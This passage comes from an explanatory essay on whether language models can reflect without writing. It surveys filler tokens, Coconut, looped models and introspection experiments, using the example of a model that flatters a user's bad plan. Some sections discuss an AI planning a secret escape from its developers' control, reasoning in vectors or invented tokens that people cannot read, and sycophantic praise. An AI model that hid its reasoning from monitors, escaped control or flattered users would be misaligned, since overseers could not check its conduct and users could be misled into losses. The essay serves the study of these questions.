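| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

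A handful of written steps therefore adds little in theory, but one step per instruction is enough for the cups. Li and colleagues similarly found that, at fixed precision, $T$ written steps let a transformer solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. In their experiments, written steps also greatly improved accuracy at composing rearrangements, especially for models with few layers. A 2026 result in the survey shows that simplified attention is unnecessary in one important case, because a transformer with the usual kind of attention and no limit on written steps can imitate any Turing machine at logarithmic precision.

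None of these proofs requires the written steps to mean anything in English. To imitate a Turing machine, for example, the transformer writes symbols that record what the machine did at each step. Later passes use this record to work out where the machine is on its tape and what the machine last wrote there.

### Dots that mean nothing

Filler tokens show the difference between producing text and adding steps. If a 60-layer model must produce 100 dots before it answers, it gains 100 more positions at which to compute. But the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they carry no result back to layer 1, and the longest chain of steps is still 60 layers. A polynomial number of dots makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so the model stays within TC⁰.

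The extra width can still be useful. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (*Let's Think Dot by Dot*, 2024) trained small four-layer models to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For instance, 10, 73 and 27 do, because their first digits add up to 10, which counts as zero, and so do their second digits. With lists of 12 three-digit items, models that answered immediately got 66% right, which was close to guessing, while models with dots got 100%. Dots suit this problem because each dot can add up a different pair of items at the same time, and the next layer can then look for a third item to match each sum.

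Models trained on dots alone did no better than models that answered immediately. They learned to use the dots when the training data also included written solutions whose steps were independent of one another. Written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones did not help, presumably because dots cannot replace steps that must be done in sequence.

Pfau and colleagues noted that older commercial models, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt found that newer models do benefit. Using a count to 100 as filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on generated arithmetic problems from 47% to 59%, and repeating the problem ten times helped about as much. On his competition problems, dots and meaningless Latin worked nearly as well as numbers. The earliest model with a measurable benefit was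 Claude 3 Opus, so the ability existed for some time before anyone noticed it.

Greenblatt describes this as "(very basic) meta-cognition", which would be relevant to reflection, but a model could benefit from more room to compute without representing anything about its own thinking. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found evidence for this simpler explanation inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve small systems of equations, such as finding $3y - 79$ when $x = 51$ and $y = 2x - 21$. Solving this one step by step gives 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. When DeepSeek V3 answered immediately, these values appeared in order from earlier to later layers at the position of the answer. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots. In written reasoning, by contrast, each value appeared just before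 the model wrote it down.

The dots seem to give the model more places to do what it already does in one pass. They also let it process the question repeatedly, which may be why filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these equations from 31% to 61% even though the chain was no shorter. The model does use the hidden states at the dots. Replacing them with states from a different question made that question's answer much more likely, although the model rarely gave it.

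### Is one pass too shallow for reflection?

The argument from shallowness can now be tested on the model that praises the meal-kit plan. To appraise its inclination silently, the model might have to do the following:

1. Work out that the plan loses money.
2. Represent its own inclination to praise the plan.
3. Compare the inclination with a standard, for example that praise should not cost people their savings.
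4. Reach a verdict against the inclination.
5. Tone down the reply.

The model can do the first two steps at the same time, so the longest chain has about four steps. None of them seems to need many layers. Attention makes comparisons in every layer by scoring how well one vector matches another. Toning down the reply could be as simple as lowering the probability of "bold".

The multi-hop experiments give a rough idea of how many layers such a step takes. In Biran and colleagues' 40-layer model, the answer appeared about nine layers after the bridge entity. At that rate, a 60-layer model has room for six steps. This estimate is very loose because steps and models differ, but it suggests that four could fit. Claude Opus 4.5's success on most four-hop questions when the facts were in the prompt suggests the same.

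The theorems about TC⁰ don't rule out comparing one inclination with one standard in a single forward pass either. They concern problems that need more sequential steps as the input grows, and this comparison doesn't need more steps when the user's business plan is 50 pages long. The model has more to read, but it can do most of the reading in parallel.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. If the inclination to praise forms only at layer 50, when the model is settling on its words, only ten layers remain for appraising it. Biran and colleagues found the same problem with two-hop questions. The model could avoid the problem if it represented early on, for example from the user's hopeful tone, that this is the sort of request it tends to answer with flattery. Otherwise it may have to start praising before it can appraise the inclination. Once it has written "bold", the word is available from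 layer 1, and the model can still continue with "but you would lose $3 on every kit". It would then be correcting itself in the reply without having written any reasoning about its motives.

A single pass is also well suited to weighing many considerations at once. For example, a model can detect in the same pass that the user is a beginner, the figures are wrong and the tone is anxious. Railton's fluent agents weigh many considerations together in much the same way.

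### When deliberation returns to its own conclusions

Other reflection is much longer. Suppose the model first concludes that its flattery is bad because it costs people money. It then considers that encouragement keeps beginners going, and that some of them eventually succeed. It wonders whether this is a good reason or just an excuse produced by its inclination to flatter. To find out, it imagines how a user who had lost their savings would see the flattery, and this makes it doubt its original standard. Each step starts from the previous conclusion, and nobody can say in advance how many steps the reflection will take.

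A single pass can't keep this up for long, because it has a fixed number of layers and can't add more for a hard question. Returning to an earlier question is especially difficult, because the lower layers that handled it have already run. The upper layers need their own copy of anything they reuse, as Wang and colleagues found with the facts in their toy model. A model that writes down its conclusions can run all its layers again on the latest one.

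Sheffield and colleagues make a similar distinction about dangerous plans. A model might consider many strategies in parallel, but to carry out something as complicated as a secret escape from its developers' control, it would probably have to develop one strategy and revise it repeatedly. They therefore expect ordinary models to do much of this reasoning in text, where people can look for it. The same argument should apply to extended reflection, but it gives less reason to expect a brief disapproval of flattery to appear in the text.

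How much this matters depends on the theory of endorsement. An ideal advisor who considers everything relevant would need an enormous number of steps. Korsgaard's test might take only a few in an easy case, but many if the agent had to work out what would happen if everyone acted on the principle. Frankfurt's and Bratman's theories are the least affected, because they rely on standing attitudes. Maya may have spent weeks forming her policy about cigarettes, but she can apply it in a moment at a party. Similarly, a model could need pages of text to form a policy against flattery but only one pass to act on it, if the policy was in its prompt or training had made it part of the model.

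Even the longest deliberation needs extra serial steps, but those steps don't have to be in words. Feeding a hidden state back into the first layer adds serial depth without producing any text. Writing out a hundred dots adds none, even though the dots are text. Sheffield and colleagues also discuss models trained to reason in an invented vocabulary with no particular relationship to human language. A thousand of these tokens allow a chain of reasoning as long as a thousand English tokens do, so the flattering model could reconsider its motives just as many times in symbols nobody else can read.

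## How do models reason in continuous vectors instead of text?

The main designs for latent reasoning are vector feedback, which feeds the last hidden state back into the model in place of the next word, and recurrent depth, which runs a block of layers several times for each word. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that feeding back a vector lengthens the sequence, just as writing a word does, while repeating layers does not. With vector feedback, the flattering model might replace the sentence "each kit loses $3" with a vector that nobody can read. With repeated layers, it would still write word by word, but it could process the plan several times before writing "bold".

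### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta, 2024) introduced the best-known design with vector feedback, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After the question, a special marker switches the model into a silent mode, where it feeds its final hidden state back in unchanged as its next input. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought. After a set number of rounds, another marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

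Nobody can write out examples of good continuous thoughts for a model to imitate, so the training starts from written solutions. The model first learns to produce the whole solution in words. Each later stage replaces one more written step with one or two continuous thoughts, starting from the first step, until no written steps remain. The training scores the model only on the remaining text, so a continuous thought doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what comes next.

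Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on two kinds of problem. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems. In ProsQA, which they created, the model must work out which of two invented categories something belongs to from a long list of statements about how the categories are related.

| How GPT-2 answered | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| With a written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
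| With continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Staged training, blank tokens in place of the vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Staged training, nothing in place of the written steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| At once, with no training on solution steps | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On the math problems, Coconut achieved about two thirds of the accuracy gain that written reasoning gave over answering immediately. On ProsQA, it beat written reasoning by almost 20 percentage points. Training in stages was essential, since a model trained only on the final stage scored 14.4% on GSM8K, no better than one that answered immediately.

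### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues explained the ProsQA result by suggesting that a vector might hold several possible next steps until it becomes clear which one leads to the answer. Suppose that every dax is both a wug and a zug, that every wug is a blicket, and that Rex is a dax. To work out whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple, a model that reasons in writing has to choose between "Rex is a wug" and "Rex is a zug", and the second doesn't lead to the answer.

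To look for this, they interrupted the silent reasoning and made the model continue in words. In one example, after the first continuous thought, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. They interpreted this as a search that explores several branches before settling on one. But an ordinary model also spreads its next-word probabilities over several words, so a spread alone doesn't show that the vector keeps the alternatives available for later steps.

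Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a vector can do this. They treated each category as a point in a network and each statement as a one-way link. Their transformer has only two layers. After $c$ rounds, its continuous thought is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

Here $V_c$ is the set of points within $c$ links of the start, $|V_c|$ is the number of those points, and $u_v$ is the vector for point $v$. The thought is the sum of the vectors for all the points reached so far, scaled to a length of one. The paper calls such a sum a superposition.

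For Rex, $t_0$ is the vector for Rex alone. The first round adds dax, the second adds wug and zug, and the third adds blicket. In each round, the first layer marks every link with the two points it connects. In the second layer, the thought attends to all links that start from a point already in the sum and adds the points at their far ends. A final operation removes noise and makes the weights equal again. To answer the question, the model picks whichever of blicket and gorple has the larger share of the sum, which is blicket because gorple has none.

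If the longest route the model might need has $D$ links, this takes $D$ rounds. The best method known for a transformer that writes out its steps takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2$ in a network of $n$ points. Nobody has proved that written reasoning can't do better, and Zhu, Hao and colleagues list this as an open problem. Their proof also gives every point a direction at right angles to all the others, so the vector must have at least as many numbers as there are tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vectors fall far short of this, with 768 numbers for about 50,000 tokens.

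They then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA questions to see whether it would learn this method. It got nearly all of them right, while a 12-layer model with written reasoning got 83%. The small model's continuous thoughts were more similar to the vectors for reachable categories than to those for unreachable ones, and most similar to those on the correct path. Training had shown the model only the correct path, but its thoughts still gave extra weight to other categories at the edge of the search. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) gives a mathematical account of why this happens in a simplified two-layer model. Training limits how strongly the model favors nearby links, so it never puts all its weight on one branch.

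### Do the vectors do any work?

On ProsQA, Coconut did almost as well with blank tokens, or with nothing, in place of its continuous thoughts. Most of its gain over written reasoning must therefore have come from the staged training rather than the continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues noticed this and suggested that computing capacity did not limit performance on these puzzles.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) gave Coconut's staged training on ProsQA to GPT-2 and three somewhat newer models, all pretrained on ordinary text. Removing the continuous thoughts from the finished models lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. They also decoded the hidden states at each round and found that the final answer dominated from the start in the Coconut model, whereas in a model that wrote its steps, the next category on the path dominated at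 first and the final answer took over only at the end. The Coconut model had apparently found the answer in a single forward pass and then copied it from one thought to the next.

Their results were very different for small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles. A two-layer model got 94.5% with its continuous thoughts and 13.8% without them. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so removing the thoughts must also have disrupted how the model answers. These models did show signs of superposition, and their accuracy depended much more on the width of the vectors than on the number of layers, as one would expect if a single vector has to hold many candidates.

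So the theory seems to describe a method that small specialized models learn but that models trained on text tend not to use. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary training teaches a model to commit to one word in its last layers, the same layers that produce the vector Coconut feeds back.

They found a similar collapse in QwQ-32B, a much larger model, using Soft Thinking. This method needs no extra training and feeds back into the model an average of the vectors for possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. The model processed these averages almost exactly as it processed the most likely word alone. However, there was little to collapse, since the averages' typical uncertainty was about that of a 96-to-4 split between two words.

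Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested Coconut in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by replacing the reasoning for one question with the reasoning for another. If a model relies on its reasoning, this swap should lower its accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% when the researchers swapped its written steps, but stayed at 61% when they swapped its continuous thoughts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the continuous thoughts are mostly placeholders.

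The swap was a somewhat unfair test. The models had learned to produce continuous thoughts on invented logic puzzles but then had to answer exam questions on subjects such as history and law, so there was little reason for the vectors to contain anything useful. The vectors still had some effect, since about 18% of Llama's answers changed after the swap.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a Coconut model on questions paired with a passage full of hints about the correct answer. The trained model answered nearly all questions correctly when the hints favored the correct answer, 13% when there were no hints, and almost none when the hints favored a wrong answer. Its reliance on hints rose sharply when continuous thoughts replaced the first written steps. The model had also trained longer on the hints by then, which could explain part of the rise. Zhang and colleagues call their account of the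 causes largely speculative.

The main text of the Coconut paper, which Hao and colleagues revised in August 2026, cites the theory of superposition but does not answer these criticisms. Their best reply would be the GSM8K result, in which continuous thoughts beat the same number of blank tokens by ten points after the same staged training. The blank tokens gave the model as many extra positions for computation, so the advantage presumably came from what the vectors carried. When Hao and colleagues decoded one thought from a math problem, they found intermediate values of the calculation. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the 34% score with GPT-2, so the result is not a fluke of one training run. It seems that continuous thoughts can carry intermediate results, but that models often learn to do without them when the task allows it.

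### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a recurrent-depth model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. It has just eight distinct layers, arranged in three groups:

1. Two opening layers turn the text into a set of vectors, $e$.
2. Four middle layers take $e$ together with a current state and produce a new state. The state starts as random noise, $s_0$, and after that $s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$, where $R$ stands for the four layers.
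3. After $r$ repetitions, two closing layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next word.

With 32 repetitions, each word passes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers. During training, the researchers varied the number of repetitions randomly around an average of 32 so that the model would work at many depths. The middle layers receive $e$ at every repetition, so the same layers can use the question again each time, which they can't do in an ordinary forward pass.

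More repetitions helped most on harder problems. On SciQ, which mainly requires recalling scientific facts, Huginn scored 85% with four repetitions and peaked at about 94% with 16. On the harder science questions of the ARC challenge set, it scored at chance with four repetitions and was still improving between 16 and 32, reaching 38% at 32. The number of useful repetitions also depended on how much information the prompt contained. Without worked examples, Huginn's ARC scores leveled off after 8 to 12 repetitions, but with 25 to 50 examples they kept rising until about 32.

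The largest gain was on GSM8K, where Huginn went from 0% with one repetition to 35% with 32. This overstates the benefit of looping, because Huginn rarely ran just one repetition during training. For a fairer comparison, Geiping and colleagues trained a version of the model on the same data with a single pass through the middle layers. At the same early point in training, the looped model scored 9% and the single-pass version 2%, though the looped model had used far more computation.

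More importantly, Huginn was writing out its reasoning when it got 35%. When Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had it answer GSM8K questions without doing so, in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, it got 3.1% with four repetitions, 4.9% with 32, and did no better with 256. The repetitions had improved each written step but could not replace the writing. Coconut's much smaller GPT-2 got 34% on the same kind of problem silently, after training on thousands of worked solutions. Huginn had no training in solving such problems silently. The difference suggests that extra silent computation helps little until a model learns how to use it.

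Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps in Huginn's states. They gave it small sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7, and kept 67 that it got right. The intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly among the model's candidates in the first few repetitions, with the answer usually ahead. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result should have led first. At around the sixth repetition, the two briefly changed places in most examples. This could mean that the model was checking its answer against the intermediate result, but Lu and colleagues leave the question open.

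They call the evidence for a silent chain of thought limited but do not claim to have ruled one out. Their tools are a serious limitation. One method decoded the state after the fourth middle layer into words like "friendships", while another decoded it into sensible digits. They also never changed a state to see whether the answer changed. A sum with two operations may also be too easy to require steps.

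### The Ouro models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times Huginn's total. The models, from ByteDance and several universities, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Each runs its entire stack of layers four times, so a word passes through 96 layers in the smaller model, which has 24, and 192 in the larger, which has 48. The researchers started with eight loops but reduced the number because training became unstable.

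The 1.4-billion model matched ordinary models of about 4 billion parameters on most tests, and the 2.6-billion model matched ones of about 8 billion. The benefit of each further loop shrank quickly, and it reversed beyond the number of loops used in training:

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B base model | OlympiadBench, 2.6B reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 75.6% |
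| 4 | 67.5% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 39.3% |

OlympiadBench contains competition problems in mathematics and science, and the reasoning model writes out its solutions. The model's performance drops sharply after four loops, so these models probably can't handle harder questions by running more loops. They have learned a procedure of a certain length, and running it for longer makes the results worse.

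Comparisons with other companies' models can't isolate the effect of looping, because the training data also differ. Zhu, Wang and colleagues therefore trained small models on their own tasks. In one, a model had to work out nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations and give only the final answer. A three-layer model got 11% right when it ran its layers once and 92% when it ran them four times. An ordinary model with 12 distinct layers, which does as much computing as four passes through three layers, got 35%. Looping did not help models memorize more facts, since looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter.

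Looping did help models combine facts. Looped models learned to answer three-hop questions from fewer examples than ordinary models did. A looped model reuses the same layers, so it may not need the second copy of each fact that Wang and colleagues' toy model had to store.

Looping may also be faster than feeding back vectors. Zhu, Wang and colleagues proved that a simplified looped transformer can work out which points in a network are connected by routes of up to $D$ links, using a number of loops proportional to $\log D$. A chain of continuous thoughts takes about $D$ rounds. The looped model joins short routes into longer ones, doubling the length it can cover with each loop, so it could handle a route of 1,000 links in about ten loops. However, the proof assumes that each position can use information from every other, while in ordinary language models it can use only information from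 earlier positions.

### How large these models are, and who uses them

All of this research uses models that are small by 2026 standards. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Coconut and a related method, CODI, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. CODI trains a model's silent states to match the states of a model that writes out its steps. The largest model in *Looping Beyond Twice* (October 2026) has about 1.7 billion parameters. Much of the 2026 work on looping has tried to combine it with mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. Most leading models now use such designs. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) lists several attempts since April to predict how performance grows with the number of loops.

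The computation needed for training is one obstacle to going further. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) points out that looping a model $N$ times during training multiplies the computation by about $N$. A looped model is therefore worthwhile only if it beats an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation, which would usually have more parameters. Earlier studies often didn't make this comparison. Coconut has a different problem. It must compute its continuous thoughts one at a time during training, because each depends on the one before, whereas ordinary training processes all the words of a text at once.

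The Ouro team also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and gets rewards for correct answers, but saw no clear improvement. Standard software for generating text quickly assumes a fixed number of layers, which caused trouble because Ouro can stop at different depths. When the team fixed the depth at four loops, training ran normally but still didn't help, perhaps because the models were too small to gain much.

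Meta and ByteDance have published research on these designs, but that does not show that either company uses them in its products. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) still listed the recurrent depth of OpenAI's Astra among "architecture rumors" a week after the first report, and questioned whether looping had anything to do with hiding a model's reasoning. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is compatible with some looping. If Astra has about as many distinct layers as GPT-4, a factor of two would allow it to run them twice, but would not allow anything close to Huginn's 32 repetitions.

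### How much of this is deliberation?

When Maya deliberates about smoking, she goes through a series of thoughts, keeps more than one option open, sometimes changes her mind, and stops when the matter seems settled. Models that reason in vectors do something like each of these things, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The successive states of a looped model amount to a process of thought only if later ones build on earlier ones. That did not happen in one of Geiping and colleagues' abandoned training runs, where the model learned to ignore the state it received and predicted text no better with 32 repetitions than with one. The nested arithmetic is good evidence that looped models can use the results of earlier passes, because three layers that solve almost nothing in one pass could hardly reach 92% in four otherwise.

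Superposition is the best candidate for keeping options open, but a model can hold several options without weighing them. In Zhu, Hao and colleagues' proof, the vector collects every point it can reach without discarding any, and the model compares two of them at the end. Their trained model also gave extra weight to the correct path, which suggests some estimate of which branches were promising. But that is an estimate of where a route leads. To weigh its options, the flattering model would have to treat the user's savings as a reason against praising the plan and the value of encouragement as a reason for praising it. None of these experiments involved conflicting considerations.

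The evidence on whether models change their answers while reasoning comes mainly from Ouro. Zhu, Wang and colleagues had the 1.4-billion-parameter model judge whether the questions in each of 1,000 pairs meant the same thing, and read off a provisional answer after each loop. The answers after the second and fourth loops agreed for only 361 pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that the model really updates its decision, whereas Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes its reasoning, had mostly settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

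I think this reading is too generous. Two unrelated yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time if each came out "yes" as often as "no". Agreement of 36% suggests that the model tended to give one answer after the second loop and the other after the fourth, regardless of the question. An early answer may also be just an unfinished computation, like a subtotal that someone adding up numbers never took for the total. To show revision, researchers would need evidence that the model had settled on an answer and then changed it because of something it computed later. Zhu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the states without intervening on them.

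Variable stopping time is the best established of the four. Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when Coconut should stop thinking, but a fixed number of thoughts worked equally well, so they used that. Huginn can stop when another repetition barely changes its prediction for the next word. Under this rule, it took 3.5 more repetitions on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. The rule measures only how soon the prediction settles, and the wording of an answer about morality may be harder to predict, so the extra repetitions may not reflect moral deliberation.

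Ouro has a learned exit gate, a small component that gives a probability $\lambda_j$ of stopping at each loop $j$. The probability of having stopped by loop $n$ is

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

and the model stops once this exceeds a threshold that its operator chooses. The researchers trained the gate to continue only when another loop would noticeably improve the prediction of the next word. With an average of 2.5 loops, the model got about 66% on MMLU, compared with 67% for all four. The gate therefore distinguishes quite well between words that need more computing and words that don't. A simpler rule, which stopped when the hidden state had almost stopped changing, came within one or two points of it. Maya stops deliberating when she thinks she has considered enough, and it is unclear whether the gate's estimate is anything like that judgment.

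Nearly all these tests had correct answers that did not depend on the model's preferences or values. Harmful requests were a partial exception. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that Ouro gave fewer harmful responses as the number of loops increased, even beyond four, where its scores on other tests were falling. The hidden states for harmful and harmless requests also moved further apart with each loop. More silent computation thus improved something like an evaluation, which affected how the model responded. But the model was sorting users' requests. The experiment did not test whether extra loops would change how a model handles an inclination of its own, such as to praise a bad plan.

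## Do models monitor or evaluate their own states without writing?

Ouro got better at sorting its users' requests when it ran more loops. Reflection would require a model to direct this kind of computation at itself, which it could do in a weaker or stronger sense. Suppose the flattering model has a hidden state that grows stronger whenever the model is about to overpraise. This would be *tracking*, in which one internal state varies with another. If the model used that state to tone down its praise, it would be exercising *control* over its own processing. An *evaluation of a motive* is more demanding, because the model would have to assess its inclination to flatter, and that assessment would have to be able to change whether it acts on the inclination.

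Tracking is common and easy. Later layers compute everything from earlier ones, so many states in a network vary with others without representing them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) draws a comparison with computer programs, all of which use the values in their memory, but only some of which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Control is harder, but it doesn't require evaluating anything. A truck's speed limiter, for example, controls the engine without judging whether speeding is bad. Theories of reflective endorsement are about evaluation, while most experiments have tested tracking or control.

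### Recognizing a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal signal that separates entities Google's Gemma 2 models know from those they don't. For example, a model should answer when asked when LeBron James was born, but admit that it doesn't know when asked the same about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The researchers asked the models about players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

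One pattern in the hidden states was active almost only at the end of known names, and another almost only at the end of unknown ones. The "unknown" pattern responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". The researchers then used steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every question in a test set about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" pattern made the model invent details about Wilson Brown.

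The signal appears while the model is still processing the question, so it can't depend on written reasoning. Because it also affects whether the model answers, it is evidence of control as well as tracking. But it may reflect how familiar the name is rather than what the model has stored about it. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues later traced the workings of a Claude model, they found that the mechanism for recognizing a name seems to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about it. A model could classify a name as known because it is familiar, whether or not it can retrieve the relevant fact. People make a similar mistake when they feel sure they know an answer because the question sounds familiar.

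### Declining when unsure

Hampton's monkeys could decline a memory test when their memory was weak. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a similar choice. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, first with four options and then with a fifth that let them decline. All but one could write at most three tokens, so they had no room to reason in text.

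The less confident a model had been in its first-round answer, as measured by the probability it gave to the option it chose, the more often it declined in the second round. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as the alternative explanations the researchers tested. They then steered Gemma 3 27B, one of the models with the three-token limit. Adding a vector for high confidence made it decline less often, and adding the opposite vector made it decline more often.

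To build the steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues compared questions on which the model strongly preferred giving its best answer over declining with questions on which that preference was slight. This makes the steering result less impressive, because the vector may partly encode a preference for answering, and adding such a vector would be expected to produce more answers.

A separate run, in which the models rated their confidence in words from "No chance" to "Almost certain", gives better support for monitoring. These ratings helped predict when a model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities, although the ratings predicted less well than the probabilities whether the answer was right. The decision to decline and the rating presumably both draw on an internal estimate that the probabilities only partly capture.

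This is probably the best evidence that models can use one of their own states to control what they do without writing anything. It doesn't show that they represent themselves as unsure. If two answers are almost equally strong, a model can respond to the small difference between them without representing that it is itself undecided. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence signal may be a direct product of generating an answer.

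### Noticing mistakes

A model can also carry information about its own performance and fail to use it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write long chains of thought and often reach several provisional answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to judge from the hidden state at each provisional answer whether that answer was correct. In most tests, the probe scored a correct answer above an incorrect one at least 70% of the time, and it did so over 90% of the time for a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems. A probe for a smaller model could partly predict correctness before the model had stated the answer, with an accuracy of about 65% a tenth of the way through the passage leading to the answer and 79% at best.

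The models often kept writing anyway. When Zhang and colleagues stopped a model once the probe's confidence was high enough, it used up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. This is good evidence of tracking but suggests that control was weak. The tracking was not silent, because the models had been writing out their work and the hidden states reflected that text. The probe may also have picked up signs that a problem was easy rather than signs of self-monitoring.

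Some models check their answers. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on a puzzle of combining numbers to reach a target. It learned to write out its attempts and verify them. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, stopped the verification. The check affects what the model does next, but it may only compare two numbers.

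In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would recover from interference. They asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it toward the topic of body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer, although the steering continued. It recovered this way in 3.8% of responses. Without steering, it never restarted an answer this way.

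The steered model could have corrected itself without detecting a disturbance in its hidden states, because it could read in its own reply that a paragraph about lying down doesn't explain probability. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving an unsteered model the off-topic text as the start of its own reply. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did, so the decision to start again seems to come mostly from the text. After restarting, however, the steered model stayed on topic better than the text alone could explain, so some of its resistance to steering may be internal. The experiment counted only corrections that the model announced and would have missed any it made silently.

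### Injected thoughts

Asking a model about its own states is the most direct way to test whether it monitors them, but the model could answer by imitating how introspective people talk in the human writing it learned from. To address this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a known state to the model and tested whether the model reported it. To get a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the hidden state of a Claude model as it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one, while adding the vector to its hidden states.

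Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the commercial Claude models never falsely reported one in 100 trials. In one case, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, and the model immediately reported an injected thought about loudness or shouting.

Lindsey counted a response as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the injected word. A steered model tends to drift toward that word, so it could otherwise have read "bread" in its own reply and inferred the injection from it. Under this criterion, the detection had to happen silently. To test whether injections simply make the model say yes, Lindsey also injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. It did not say yes any more often.

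In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models and traced how the detection works. Their results for Gemma 3 27B depended heavily on training.

| Version of the model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
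| Chat model, refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The pretrained model did no better than chance. In another model, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, the ability appeared only after preference training, which contrasts better responses with worse ones. The last row shows the chat model after removal of a direction in its hidden states that makes it refuse requests. Macar and colleagues suspect that chat models learn to deny having thoughts, and that this suppresses correct reports. If so, a model may deny noticing anything only because it learned to, and tests that rely on what models say will underestimate how much they monitor their own states.

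The mechanism has two stages. Soon after the injection, various patterns respond to disturbances in many directions. These suppress patterns in later layers that would otherwise make the model answer "No". Largely separate machinery then identifies the injected thought. This fits the finding in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) that large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify it. In those cases, the models tended to make up a common, concrete concept.

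The ability is also fragile. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when the prompt included a document relevant to introspection, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, but a Qwen model's accuracy rose.

Singh and colleagues doubt that such models are monitoring their states. In some added trials, they left the hidden states alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported the concept as an injected thought. When the researchers added an option for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain both results.

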